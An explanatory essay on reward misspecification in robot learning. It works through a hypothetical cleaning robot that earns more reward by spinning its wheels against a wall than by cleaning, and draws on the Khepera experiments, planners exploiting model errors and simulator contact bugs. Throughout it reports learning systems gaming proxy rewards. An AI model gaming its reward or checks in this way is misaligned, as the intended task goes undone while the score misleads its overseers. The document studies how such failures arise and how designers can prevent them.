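# Unmodelled physical constraints and unintended reward maximisation: the cleaning robot stuck against a wall

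## What a reward function says and what its designer wants

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. Engineers use it to train robots to walk, grasp objects and navigate, among other things. A formula called the reward function calculates the score from some measurement of the robot's behaviour. Whether a higher score means the robot does the task better depends on how closely the score tracks the task. In a physical machine, that can depend on assumptions nobody wrote down, such as that the wheels grip the floor. If such an assumption is false, a robot may earn its highest score by staying in the condition that makes the measurement wrong.

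A hypothetical cleaning robot shows how this can happen. Its designer wants a clean floor, reasons that a robot that covers a lot of ground will pick up a lot of dirt, and sets the reward equal to the distance travelled. A wheel encoder measures this distance by counting wheel rotations. In the open room, the robot has to slow down and turn whenever it nears a chair leg or a corner. Against a wall, if the floor is smooth enough, its wheels can slip, spinning at full speed while the robot stays in place. Each rotation still counts as distance, so the robot collects more reward at the wall than it would by cleaning. After enough training, it ends up there with its wheels spinning and most of the floor still dirty.

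### The robot as a learner

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook of the field, divides the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which includes everything the agent cannot change at will. A robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensing hardware therefore normally belong to the environment. In the cleaning robot, the agent is only the program that issues motor commands. The environment includes the wheels and the encoder as well as the floor and the wall. It also includes the calculation of the reward, because the reward defines the task.

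At each time step, the agent picks an action, here a command to the two drive motors. One step later, it receives a reward and new but usually incomplete information about its situation. The physical state is the full condition of the robot and its surroundings, including where the robot is, how well its tyres grip, where the dirt is and whether the front of the casing is touching a wall. The observation is the part of this state that the sensors measure. If the only sensors are wheel encoders, driving a metre across the floor produces the same observation as spinning the wheels in place by the same amount. It also produces the same reward, because the reward is the encoder count multiplied by a constant.

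A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. Formally it assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy with a high expected return, and the return, in the simplest case, is the sum of the rewards over a run. For tasks that have no natural end, Sutton and Barto weight later rewards by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1:

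G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ below 1, the discounted sum stays finite even if the rewards never stop. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. A single reward of 5 at the next step is worth half as much. Small, steady rewards can therefore outweigh a larger one that comes once, which matters for any robot that can keep collecting rewards while staying in place.

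Learning algorithms differ, but a simple one works roughly as follows. Early in training the policy is close to random, and on a few runs the robot happens to meet a wall and keep driving. The encoder count on those runs is high, so the algorithm raises the probability of the actions that led to it. On the next runs the robot reaches the wall a little more often and stays a little longer, which produces more high counts and a further adjustment in the same direction. The robot needs no concept of walls, cleaning or cheating for this to happen. The algorithm uses observations, actions and rewards to make actions with higher returns more frequent, and dirt on the floor is not part of the calculation.

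### Intended objective and specified reward

The intended objective is what the designer wants done, here a clean floor. The specified reward is the formula the robot trains on, here wheel rotation. Researchers often call the intended objective the "true reward" and the specified reward the "proxy reward". A degenerate solution is a policy that scores high on the specified reward but fails the intended objective, such as pressing against the wall.

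In *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "specification gaming", also commonly called reward hacking, for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. They attribute such behaviour to a mistake in specifying the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. That seems right for the wall robot. Its algorithm did well as an optimiser, because it found a policy with a higher return than the one its designer had in mind.

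The designer assumed that a robot that travels farther cleans more, and that wheel rotation measures how far it travels. The first assumption fails when a robot drives up and down one clean corridor. Its encoder count accurately measures the distance covered, but distance was a poor choice of reward. At the wall, the second assumption fails too, because the wheels turn while the robot stays in place. Even a designer who wanted distance for its own sake, say to wear in new tyres on the road, would not get it from this robot.

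Sutton and Barto write that a reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game. Rewarding a cleaning robot for distance has the same problem, because driving is only a means of cleaning. Following their advice would not by itself have prevented the failure at the wall, however, because a reward for the right outcome also depends on a measurement, which can also fail physically.

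A stand-in reward can mislead even when it looks sensible. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a household robot with three rooms to clean. In one version, the true value of cleaning the attic is 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, so the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together (3 against 2.5). A simplified reward can reverse that ranking, and the reversal does the harm because a robot that follows the reward will clean the attic and bedroom in preference to the kitchen. The wheel reward has the same defect in a cruder form, since it ranks a robot that stands still above one that cleans.

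### Why designers measure something else

The designer did not reward a clean floor directly, partly because judging the real objective takes too much time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses a robot whose real objective is how happy the user would be after examining the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody can supply that judgement for every training example, so the designer uses signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user looks happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These signals follow the real objective only imperfectly.

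The other difficulty is that early success depends on chance. Even with a perfect dirt detector, a robot rewarded only once the whole floor was clean would almost never earn the reward, because its movements would be nearly random at first. Nearly every run would end with a return of zero, so the algorithm would have no basis for ranking one run above another. Designers often respond with reward shaping, which speeds up learning by adding rewards for progress towards the goal.

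Wheel rotation looks like an attractive basis for the reward. An encoder is cheap and gives a reading at every step, and from the first minute of training that reading differs between a robot that drives and one that sits idle. Sutton and Barto mention a precedent in which researchers taught robots to walk by giving a reward at each time step in proportion to forward motion. The cleaning robot differs in that its measure of motion comes from the rotation of its wheels.

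Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observe that designers tend to prefer simple reward functions that match their intuition and are easy to interpret. Their example is a car rewarded for a short travelling time. A human driver with the same instruction would still obey traffic rules and avoid endangering passers-by, because people fill in the unspoken constraints. A learning agent lacks the background knowledge to do this. Similarly, a person asked to vacuum as much floor as possible would not walk on the spot against the skirting board, so the designer may never think to rule this out.

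### Earlier cleaning robots

Cleaning machines have served as examples of badly chosen objectives for decades. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, consider an agent whose job is to vacuum a dirty floor. They suggest that a plausible measure of its performance is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In a footnote, they warn that "you often get what you ask for", and that some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. They add that the designer wants to know how clean the floor is, but that this is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt collected.

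In a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, the agent no longer needs a supply of dirt from outside, because it cleans up the dirt, dumps it all back on the floor and cleans it up again. The chapter proposes a better measure, which awards one point for each clean square of floor at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. It also recommends, as a general rule, that a performance measure describe what one wants in the environment rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. The measure must not depend on the agent's own opinion of its performance either, since an agent could then get a perfect score by deluding itself.

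The office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is best known for roughly that kind of self-deception. Amodei and colleagues invented it to illustrate several sorts of accident in machine learning, including reward hacking. If the robot earns reward for not seeing any messes, it might close its eyes, cover messes with something opaque, or hide from people so that they cannot tell it about new ones. If the reward is for the act of cleaning up, the robot may make messes to have more to clean, much as the vacuum cleaner did. The robot reappears in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), where it knocks a towel over itself to block its vision, and in *Social Impact*, a section of an online AI textbook, where it creates messes to clean.

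Amodei and colleagues attribute the closed eyes to "partially observed goals". The task is to bring an office into a certain condition, but the robot can confirm that condition only through imperfect perception, and designers often have to base the reward on what it perceives. The wall example fits this description too, because the robot gets the rewarded reading without bringing about the state of the world the designer wants.

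The reward function and the designer's aim differ here for a more ordinary reason than in the vacuum cleaner and office robot examples. To gain unintended reward, the vacuum cleaner has to put dirt back on the floor, which is odd for a cleaning machine and easy for its owner to notice, and the office robot has to interfere with its own camera. The robot at the wall does neither. Its encoder is intact and counts the turns of the wheels correctly, but the distance inferred from those turns is wrong because the tyres have lost their grip. Contact with a wall is also normal for a cleaning robot, which will touch walls many times a day and has to go near them to clean the edges of the room.

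Another case from Amodei and colleagues is closer to that of the robot at the wall. A designer notices that a robot's success at cleaning is normally proportional to the amount of bleach it uses, and rewards it for using bleach. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain. In both cases, a measure that works under everyday conditions stops working once a learner optimises it. However, the robot's bleach consumption is recorded correctly, whereas the distance recorded at the wall is false.

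The two-square "vacuum world" in the later *Intelligent Agents* shows how much depends on what the designer measures at such a boundary. A command to move left or right has no effect if it would take the agent outside the two squares, so the world in effect has walls. These walls cause no problem, because the agent always perceives its location correctly and earns its points from clean squares. If every command to move earned a point instead, an agent in the left-hand square could issue "left" a thousand times without moving and score as well as one that changed squares at every step.

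A point for each clean square also works for the real robot if somebody can observe the squares. A robot that has only wheel encoders must infer which squares it has passed over from the rotation of its wheels. When it slips against the wall, its wheels keep turning, so the calculation keeps adding squares it never reached.

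## The robot against the wall, worked with numbers

Whether a robot earns more reward at a wall than in the open room depends on how fast it drives, how long it takes to turn and what its wheels do when it hits the wall. As a constructed example, suppose the reward is the average forward rotation of the two wheels, converted into metres, with backward rotation counted as negative. The robot drives at 0.3 m/s in a room 3 m long. It takes 2 s to turn on the spot, running one wheel forwards and the other backwards at the same speed. The two rotations cancel, so the robot earns no reward while turning.

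A robot that drives back and forth needs 10 s to cross the room, which earns it 3 m, and then spends 2 s turning round. That makes 3 m every 12 s, or 0.25 m/s on average. A robot that drives into the wall and keeps its wheels spinning there earns 0.3 m/s without interruption. Over a run of ten minutes, the totals are:

Driving back and forth: 600 s × 0.25 m/s = 150 m

Slipping against the wall: 600 s × 0.3 m/s = 180 m

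The slipping robot collects 20% more reward, although its body travels at most 3 m, the length of the room. It earns reward at the full rate on the way to the wall, so the trip doesn't reduce its total.

If both robots start at one wall facing the opposite one, they earn the same for the first 10 s, so a designer who scored only ten-second runs would see no difference. After a minute, the slipping robot has earned 18 m and the other 15 m. The slipping robot is never behind, because both earn 0.3 m/s while the other robot crosses the room, and only the slipping robot earns anything while the other turns. Discounting later rewards therefore changes the size of the gap but not which robot comes out ahead.

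### What the result depends on

The robot pushing against the wall earns the most reward only if its wheels slip, turning takes time, and the reward has no term for contact with the wall.

Whether the wheels slip or stall against the wall depends on how the motors' force compares with the tyres' grip. A 3 kg robot presses on the floor with about 29 N. If the drive wheels carry all of that weight and the coefficient of friction between tyre and floor is 0.5, the tyres can push with up to about 15 N before slipping. Motors that can deliver only 12 N will therefore stall. On a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.3, the tyres slip at about 9 N, so the same motors will spin the wheels. A stalled robot earns at most the 3 m it collected on the way to the wall, compared with 150 m for driving. The same robot with the same reward could therefore learn to cross the room on one floor and to press against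 the wall on another.

Slipping wheels also drag on the floor, which slows the motors. The robot earns more at the wall than by driving only if its wheels turn faster than 0.25 m/s, or five sixths of their free speed. If drag slows them to 0.2 m/s, the robot earns about 120 m in ten minutes at the wall, and driving is the better policy. The wall example therefore works only if the motors are fairly strong and the floor is slippery.

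The cost of turning depends on the room too. For a room of length L, a speed v and a turning time τ, a robot that drives back and forth earns on average

L / (L/v + τ)

In a room 6 m long this comes to 0.27 m/s, or 164 m in ten minutes. In a space 1 m long, where the robot has to turn every few seconds, it comes to 0.19 m/s, or about 113 m. Clutter therefore increases the advantage of driving against the wall. A longer room narrows the gap between the two robots, but the gap would close completely only if turns took no time. Both robots would then score 180 m, and the reward would not lead the learner to prefer either policy.

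A robot could also avoid stopping by driving in a circle. If its wheels are 0.2 m apart and the circle has a radius of 1.25 m, its outer wheel can run at 0.3 m/s while its inner wheel runs at about 0.26 m/s. The average is 0.278 m/s, or 167 m in ten minutes, and the robot cleans the same ring of floor over and over. Circling earns more reward than driving back and forth but less than being stuck against the wall, because any curve slows one of the wheels. If the reward ignored which way each wheel turned, the robot could earn the full 0.3 m/s without a wall by spinning on the spot.

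The reward also has no term for contact. Deducting 0.1 m for every second of contact would lower the rate at the wall to 0.2 m/s, less than a driving robot earns even if it touches the wall during every turn. Deducting 0.02 m per second would leave the rate at 0.28 m/s, slightly more than circling earns, and the robot would still earn the most reward at the wall.

### Three measures of speed

So far the reward has come from the wheel encoders. A designer could instead base it on the speed the program requests from the motors, or on the distance the robot's body moves across the floor. The table gives the reward per second under each measure when the program requests 0.3 m/s.

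| Reward based on | Free travel | Slipping | Stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded speed | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| Encoder speed | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0 |
| True displacement | 0.3 m | 0 | 0 |

Commanded speed is the easiest of these to use, because it needs no sensor, but it is the worst at a wall. The robot scores its 180 m there on any floor, with any motors, and would do so even with its wheels jammed. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, note that a robot whose front touches an immobile object will not move forward whatever commands its motors receive. They describe a possible scoring term that is highest when commands to move forward produce continued forward motion, which requires measuring whether the robot moved.

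Encoder speed accounts for stalling, because a wheel that does not turn adds nothing to the count, but it does not account for slipping. *Odometry Estimation*, a documentation page for iRobot's Create 3 robot, describes slippage as a loss of traction that usually makes the wheel encoders detect more motion than the robot performed. A finer encoder would not help, since slipping inflates the Create 3's count even at 508.8 ticks per wheel rotation.

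A reward for true displacement increases only when the robot's body moves. Under that reward, the robot earns at most 3 m for ten minutes at the wall and 150 m for ten minutes of driving, so driving earns more whether the wheels slip or stall at the wall. True displacement is difficult to measure on a real robot because it requires something other than wheel encoders, such as an optical sensor that tracks the floor. It is easy to measure in a simulator, because the program that moves the robot already has its position.

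A correct position does not guarantee good behaviour, though. In *Nature versus Nurture in Evolutionary Computation*, Wales, Wells and Meeden scored simulated robots on how much of a labyrinth they covered, by dividing the floor into squares half as wide as the robot and counting the squares it visited. Many robots then wove from side to side down the corridors to visit as many squares as possible. Some clung to the walls, which slowed them so much that they never finished the route. Like the cleaning robot that drives up and down one clean corridor, these robots were rewarded for the wrong thing even though the measurement was accurate.

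### The Khepera experiment

In a well-known experiment, described in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, Floreano and Mondada (1994) wanted a real robot to explore as much as possible while avoiding obstacles, and they scored it largely on wheel speed. They used a genetic algorithm, which tests a population of controllers, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this over many generations. The score that decides which controllers survive is called the fitness function, and it serves the same purpose as the reward function in reinforcement learning.

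Floreano and Mondada's robot, the Khepera, is round, measures 55 mm across and weighs 70 g. It has two driven wheels with encoders and eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects, six at the front and two at the back. They put it in a loop-shaped corridor, about 80 by 50 cm on the outside and 8 to 12 cm wide, with polystyrene walls and a floor of thick paper. A small neural network turned the eight sensor readings into speeds for the two wheels, and the genetic algorithm adjusted the network's connection strengths.

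The same robot ran all 80 networks in a generation, one after another. Each network controlled it for 80 steps of 300 ms, or 24 s, and then random wheel speeds moved it for 5 s so that the next network would not start where the last one stopped. A generation took about 39 minutes, so a run of 100 generations took about 65 hours.

Floreano and Mondada wanted the score to depend only on quantities that the robot could measure itself, so that it could eventually learn in any environment without an outside observer. That ruled out an external measurement of its position. They chose

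Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)

Here V is the average rotation speed of the two wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds, and i is the reading of the most active infrared sensor. Each lies between 0 and 1. V is high when the wheels turn fast in either direction, the middle factor is high when the robot drives straight, and the last factor is high when nothing is close to the robot.

The next table gives the score for five situations, first with the published formula and then without the factor (1 − i). The infrared reading is assumed to reach its maximum of 1 on contact.

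| Situation | V | Δv | i | Full formula | Without (1 − i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving straight in the open | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Turning in the open | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spinning on the spot in the open | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a wall, wheels slipping | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Against a wall, wheels stalled | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the turn, V stays at 1 to show only the effect of the difference between the wheel speeds. A real turn would score lower because it also slows a wheel. On the scale that Floreano and Mondada use to plot the function, a difference of 0.25 corresponds to one wheel at full speed and the other at half speed. V is then about 0.75 and the score about 0.38.

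Without the infrared factor, a Khepera pressed against a wall with its wheels spinning would score 1 per step, the same as one driving straight and twice as much as one turning. A robot that drove straight for 60 of its 80 steps and turned for the other 20 would average (60 × 1 + 20 × 0.5)/80 = 0.875, whereas one that slipped against the wall throughout would average 1. As with the cleaning robot, turning lowers the score but contact does not. The infrared factor, (1 − i), reverses the ranking because contact then scores 0 however fast the wheels spin.

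This is an inference from the formula. Floreano and Mondada report no run without (1 − i), and they do not say whether the Khepera's wheels slip or stall against the polystyrene. If they stall, V falls to 0 and the robot gets no reward while touching the wall, even without the infrared factor.

### What the robots did

In the runs that Floreano and Mondada do report, the best robots of the first generations drove straight at about 2 mm/s out of a possible 80 mm/s, a V of about 0.025. They could not yet distinguish a wall from open space, so whether they hit one depended largely on where they started. Most of the other robots rotated in place, and a robot that does this at full speed scores 0. Neither group had found a way to exploit the score, and their networks were still close to random.

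By about the 50th generation, the best robots were driving complete laps without touching the walls. Later generations improved only in speed, which peaked at 48 mm/s even though V rewards speed up to 80 mm/s. Floreano and Mondada attribute this to the robot's slow reactions. It reads its sensors every 300 ms, so at 80 mm/s it would travel 24 mm between readings. In the narrowest parts of the corridor, the 55 mm wide robot has only 25 mm to spare. In *Evolution of neural control structures*, Mondada and Floreano credit the factor (1 − i) with producing this slower and more careful robot. The factor therefore affected how the robot drove in open stretches as well as its score at a wall.

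That article also describes preliminary runs in which a different factor was missing. Mondada and Floreano scored the robots with V(1 − i), which they had thought the best indicator of the behaviour they wanted, but which has no penalty for turning. The robots drove in circles slightly smaller than the largest open space available, which kept the wheels turning fast and the walls at a distance. Mondada and Floreano thought this very smart, but it was not navigation, so they added a factor for straightness. They tried several versions before settling on the square root, which penalises gentle curves more than a factor of (1 − Δv) would. With a Δv of 0.04, the square root lowers the score by 20% instead of 4%.

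The circling is the closest the Khepera work comes to testing the argument about the wall. When one factor was missing, a real robot trained on this kind of score settled into an unwanted behaviour that the designers had not foreseen. This does not show that the robot would have settled against a wall if the missing factor had been (1 − i), because a robot can circle without its wheels slipping, but its wheels must slip to keep turning against a wall.

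The same formula V(1 − i) later produced much better driving in a different physical setting. *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* describes a Khepera with a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps and an arena with a corner where it could recharge. A robot could live for up to 150 steps, and its score was the sum of V(1 − i) over its life, divided by 150. Floreano and Mondada noted that a robot could still do reasonably well by spinning in place far from the walls. Such a robot would run out of power after 50 steps, so it could score at most 50/150, or 0.33. They put the highest score achievable in practice at 0.7.

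After ten days and 240 generations, the best robot drove across the arena at nearly full speed in slightly curved lines. It returned to the charger with about a tenth of its charge left, although the formula has no term for the charger. Circling was no longer the best policy because the robot now needed power.

### Evidence on contact

The Khepera papers give only indirect evidence about robots that got stuck. A few early robots drove backwards, towards the side with only two sensors. Floreano and Mondada write that these robots were likely to get stuck in corners without detecting them, and that they soon disappeared from the population. If the infrared readings in those corners had been low and the wheels had kept spinning at equal speed, the formula would have given the stuck robots a high score. Their disappearance suggests that the wheels stalled or slowed, or that the sensors still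 picked up some of the wall, but the published results don't show which.

A simulated Khepera robot is a clearer example of a wall lowering the score. Keller and Menghrajani (2004), in *Evolution of vision-based navigation Simulation using a simple, ultra-fast simulator*, a student report from the Swiss university EPFL, scored robots on the speed of their motors. The same controller could score from 0.053 to 0.592, depending on the run. The score was very low if the robot got stuck in a wall near the start of a run and higher if it got stuck near the end. Getting stuck in that simulator evidently reduced the measured speed, as a stalled wheel would under the encoder reward.

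In a corridor, the robots found another way to get a high score. Keller and Menghrajani required both motors to run forwards, but the robots still ran in small circles. Once the score also required a straight path, one version of the robot learned to navigate the corridor, but it scored lower than another version that only oscillated.

*E1 Laboratory Exercises Evolutionary Robotics*, written by Zappetti and Bhaskaran for students at the same university, uses a similar score. Its default fitness function returns the mean velocity of a simulated cart driven by its two front wheels, and does not account for obstacles. Zappetti and Bhaskaran tell students that a well-tuned algorithm can eventually solve the maze with this score by finding a robot that always follows the same trajectory. This assumes that hitting a wall lowers the velocity the simulator reports. If that velocity were calculated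 from the rotation of wheels that could slip freely, a robot pressed against the nearest wall would score at least as well as one that had learned the way through the maze.

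## Four places where the wall can be missing

An engineer who calls the wall "unmodelled" may mean any of four things: the reward has no term for touching it, none of the robot's sensors detects it, the model the robot uses to plan its movements doesn't include it, or the simulator in which the robot trains simulates contact with it incorrectly. The robot may end up pushing against the wall in each case, but a repair for one cause can be useless against another.

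A similar term, "model misspecification", is narrower. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) uses it for an agent that trains in one environment and then runs in a perturbed version of it. That fits a robot trained in a faulty simulator, but not one trained on the floor it later cleans.

### The reward has no term for contact

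In the numerical example, the wall is missing only from the reward. Suppose the designer adds a bumper switch that closes when the front of the casing touches something, and passes its signal to the policy without changing the reward. The robot can now detect the wall, but it still earns 180 m there and 150 m by driving, so the best policy is unchanged. The bumper may even make that policy easier to learn, because a robot that slides off the wall can detect the lost contact and drive back.

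An accurate planning model would not help either. Even with the right walls, friction and dirt in the model, the planner would compare the two returns and send the robot to the wall. Only a change to the reward, floor or motors would change which policy earns more. On a floor where the wheels stall against the wall, driving earns more under the same reward, so the designer may not discover the omission until somebody mops the floor and the wheels slip instead.

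### The sensors give the same readings in two states

If the sensors give the same readings in two physical states, no reward computed from those readings can tell the states apart. Write h(s) for the readings in state s, and f for the formula that turns readings into a reward. Let s₁ be driving freely and s₂ slipping against the wall. For a robot with only wheel encoders,

h(s₁) = h(s₂), and therefore f(h(s₁)) = f(h(s₂))

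This holds for every formula f. The designer can cap the encoder count, square it or feed it to a neural network, and the robot will still earn as much for slipping as for driving. The designer also can't deduct reward for contact, because no reading shows when the robot is touching anything.

Past readings can sometimes distinguish a robot that is moving from one whose wheels are slipping against a wall. If the reward can depend on the whole sequence of readings and commands, two runs look alike only when their entire sequences match. Suppose the longest straight path through the room is 3 m. If the encoder records more than 3 m of driving without a turn, it must be wrong, and at 0.3 m/s the program could detect this after 10 s. This check requires knowing the length of the longest straight path, which the encoder does not measure. In a 20 m corridor, a robot that started at the wall could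 slip for more than a minute before the recorded distance exceeded the corridor's length. It could also restart the count by turning slightly every few seconds without leaving the wall.

Earlier readings are more useful for catching sudden errors. Wahby and Hamann's *On the Tradeoff Between Hardware Protection and Optimization Success* describes a small Lego car that learned to park and calculated its own score from four ultrasonic distance sensors. The sensors could greatly overestimate the distance to a smooth surface when they faced it at a flat angle. The program therefore kept the previous reading whenever a new one differed from it by more than a set threshold. A slipping wheel would pass this check, because its count keeps rising at the usual rate.

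Additional sensors can tell the states apart directly. The table gives the readings expected from simple physics. Its last column is for a robot whose wheels have lost contact with the floor.

| Sensor | Driving freely | Slipping at the wall | Stalled at the wall | Wheels off the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel encoder | Turning | Turning | Stopped | Turning |
| Motor current | Low | Higher | Highest | Lowest |
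| Front bumper | Open | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Camera or laser | View changes | View stays the same | View stays the same | View stays the same |

An electric motor draws more current the harder it has to push. On a level floor at steady speed, the cleaning robot only has to overcome a little rolling resistance, while wheels slipping on a wet floor push with about 9 N. A motor-current sensor, such as the one on the research robot OBELIX, could detect that difference, but a thick carpet would raise the current too. A front bumper detects the wall but does not distinguish a stuck robot from one that brushes past, and it isn't triggered if the robot reverses into something. With a camera, the program can check whether the picture changes while the wheels turn. This fails in the dark, and it may fail close to a blank wall, which can look the same even as the robot moves along it. A laser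 scanner measures the distance to surrounding objects, so the program can work out the robot's position without counting wheel rotations.

Some robot vacuums already compare laser readings with wheel movement. According to a support page from Vorwerk, a German appliance maker, the company's robot calculates its position from several sources, including a laser scanner and a count of wheel revolutions. When the sources do not match, the robot has trouble locating itself and reports an error. One cause is a wheel turning in the air. Vorwerk says this can happen when the robot drives over the legs of a rocking chair, pushes a very light carpet in front of it, cleans a soft shag-pile carpet, or backs against a wall and briefly lifts off the ground.

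That last cause is close to the wall example, although Vorwerk describes a navigation error, not behaviour learned from reward. A mismatch also does not show which sensor is wrong. The laser scans at a height of about 10 cm, and according to the support page, pets or people moving nearby can interfere with it. If a designer deducted reward for every mismatch, the robot might lose reward because a pet walked past.

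The reward can also depend on information that the policy doesn't receive. In a simulator, the designer can reward true displacement while giving the policy only what the real sensors would measure. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (Marot, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement for a robot on children's inline skates. The wheels had no encoders, so the policy had to infer wheel speed and slipping from the joints and a motion sensor in the torso. During training, the reward used the robot's true forward speed. A second network, which estimated future rewards, also received that speed and the external forces on the robot.

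A cleaning robot trained this way would earn nothing for slipping, but if its policy received only encoder readings, the robot would not detect that it had reached the wall. It might learn to turn after every 3 m of wheel rotation. That would work in the training room if the robot always started at one end, but it would fail in a room of a different length.

### The robot plans with a model that has no wall

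Some robots learn a model that predicts how each command will change their state. They use it to compare possible sequences of commands, carry out the first part of the best one, and then plan again. Suppose the cleaning robot learned its model on open floor and is now rewarded for true displacement, so slipping earns nothing. The model predicts that driving forward for one second moves the robot 0.3 m, wherever it is.

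When the robot is at the wall, a planner that looks 10 s ahead predicts that driving straight on will cover 3 m. Turning round takes 2 s, which leaves 8 s to drive 2.4 m, so the planner chooses to drive straight on. The robot does not move, and the next calculation gives the same result. The robot keeps pushing against the wall and receives no reward, even though the reward is correctly specified.

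New experience can correct the model if its inputs distinguish the wall from open floor. With a bumper signal, the model can learn that a forward command moves the robot 0.3 m per second when the bumper switch is open and 0 when it is closed. At the wall, it then predicts no movement from driving on, so the planner chooses to turn. If the model receives only the motor command, it has to average over both situations. After spending a tenth of its time stuck, the robot would predict 0.27 m per second of forward drive everywhere. The predicted distances would be 2.7 m for driving on and 2.16 m for turning, so the planner would still choose to drive on. More time at the wall would reduce both predictions in the same proportion, so driving on would still rank first.

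The planner also has to look far enough ahead. If it considers only the next 2 s, even a corrected model predicts no movement from either pushing or turning, so the robot has no reason to turn.

In *TAMPC* (2020), Zhong, Zhang and Berenson's group at the University of Michigan tested robots in roughly this situation. They trained models on random movements in open space, then put the robots among walls. Each task was either to push a block to a target or to slide a peg into a hole. The robots had no vision and could detect a wall only by the force of contact. The objective was right, since it was to bring the block or peg closer to its goal. A planner with the fixed model failed all ten trials on each of eight tasks, including two on a real robot arm.

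A second planner, which updated its predictions from recent experience, also failed every trial. Zhong and colleagues suggest that it had too little information about movement near the walls, applied what it learned there too widely, or did not plan far enough ahead. Evidently, new experience does not always free a stuck robot, even when it contradicts the robot's model.

Their own controller checks explicitly for this failure. It treats the situation as a trap if several consecutive movements differ from the model's predictions by more than a set tolerance and the robot's average progress then falls below 60% of its fastest movement in open space. It then stops pursuing the goal for a while and favours any movement, even away from the goal. Afterwards, it penalises actions similar to the one that led into the trap. This controller succeeded in 6 to 10 out of 10 trials on every task. Two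 older methods for escaping traps did as well or better on some of the peg tasks, but neither succeeded more than once in 10 trials on either block task.

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return, so it tends to pick plans whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose the robot compares 100 plans that would each really earn 2 m, and the model's error on each is a random amount between −0.5 and +0.5 m. The chosen plan will have a predicted return of about 2.5 m but will still earn 2 m. If the plans' true returns differ, a large overestimate can make the planner choose a bad plan over a good one. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that an agent can exploit a model's errors in this way to reach high predicted rewards, with potentially catastrophic results.

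The textbook adds that engineers usually train a model to predict accurately, but the robot needs it to choose good actions. For example, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, inside several learned simulators and then tested them in a separate, hand-built physics model. Every simulator trained from scratch produced policies that fell over or stood still. Prediction accuracy did not show which simulators would produce walking, and in a larger comparison it ranked them partly in reverse. The tests used a physics model instead of the real robot, so they do not settle which policies would walk on hardware.

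*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends collecting new real-world data whenever the robot exploits an inaccurate model, and retraining the model on it. If that is too slow, the designer can make the planner account for the model's uncertainty or keep its plans close to situations in the training data. A robot that had never touched a wall would then treat its predicted speed of 0.3 m per second there as unreliable. These precautions can also make a robot avoid useful unvisited places, such as the floor along the walls. *Learning Skills to Patch Plans Based on Inaccurate Models* (2020) proposes abandoning the plan where the model fails and switching to a skill learned from expert demonstrations.

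### The simulator gets contact wrong

Many robots first train in a simulator, where a program called a physics engine calculates how bodies move and touch. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, defines the reality gap as the difference between simulated and real environments, including how things move, what the sensors measure and how the motors respond. Contact is a large part of this gap. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robotic grasping, explains that most engines treat bodies as rigid and simplify their surfaces to limit computation, which leaves out much of how soft materials deform and how friction varies.

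Contact errors can add energy that has no physical source. A physics engine calculates positions only at separate time steps. With a step of 10 ms, a foot falling at 2 m/s moves 2 cm between calculations, so it can end up inside the floor before the engine registers a contact. The engine then has to push it out. If the push is too strong, the foot leaves the floor faster than it arrived, and a policy that repeats the movement can use the extra energy to travel.

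Several simulated creatures have moved in this way. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolved robots and other designs by computer. In one case, Cheney's group evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved into bodies of only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the corrective force made the bodies vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers increased damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated.

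Lehman and colleagues also describe virtual creatures that Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, built from connected blocks in the 1990s. Some bred for swimming twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the motion calculations accumulated and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some bred for jumping knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. In the video game NERO, robots meant to learn to walk around walls learned to wiggle up and over them because of a little-known bug in the game engine, which the developers then had to fix.

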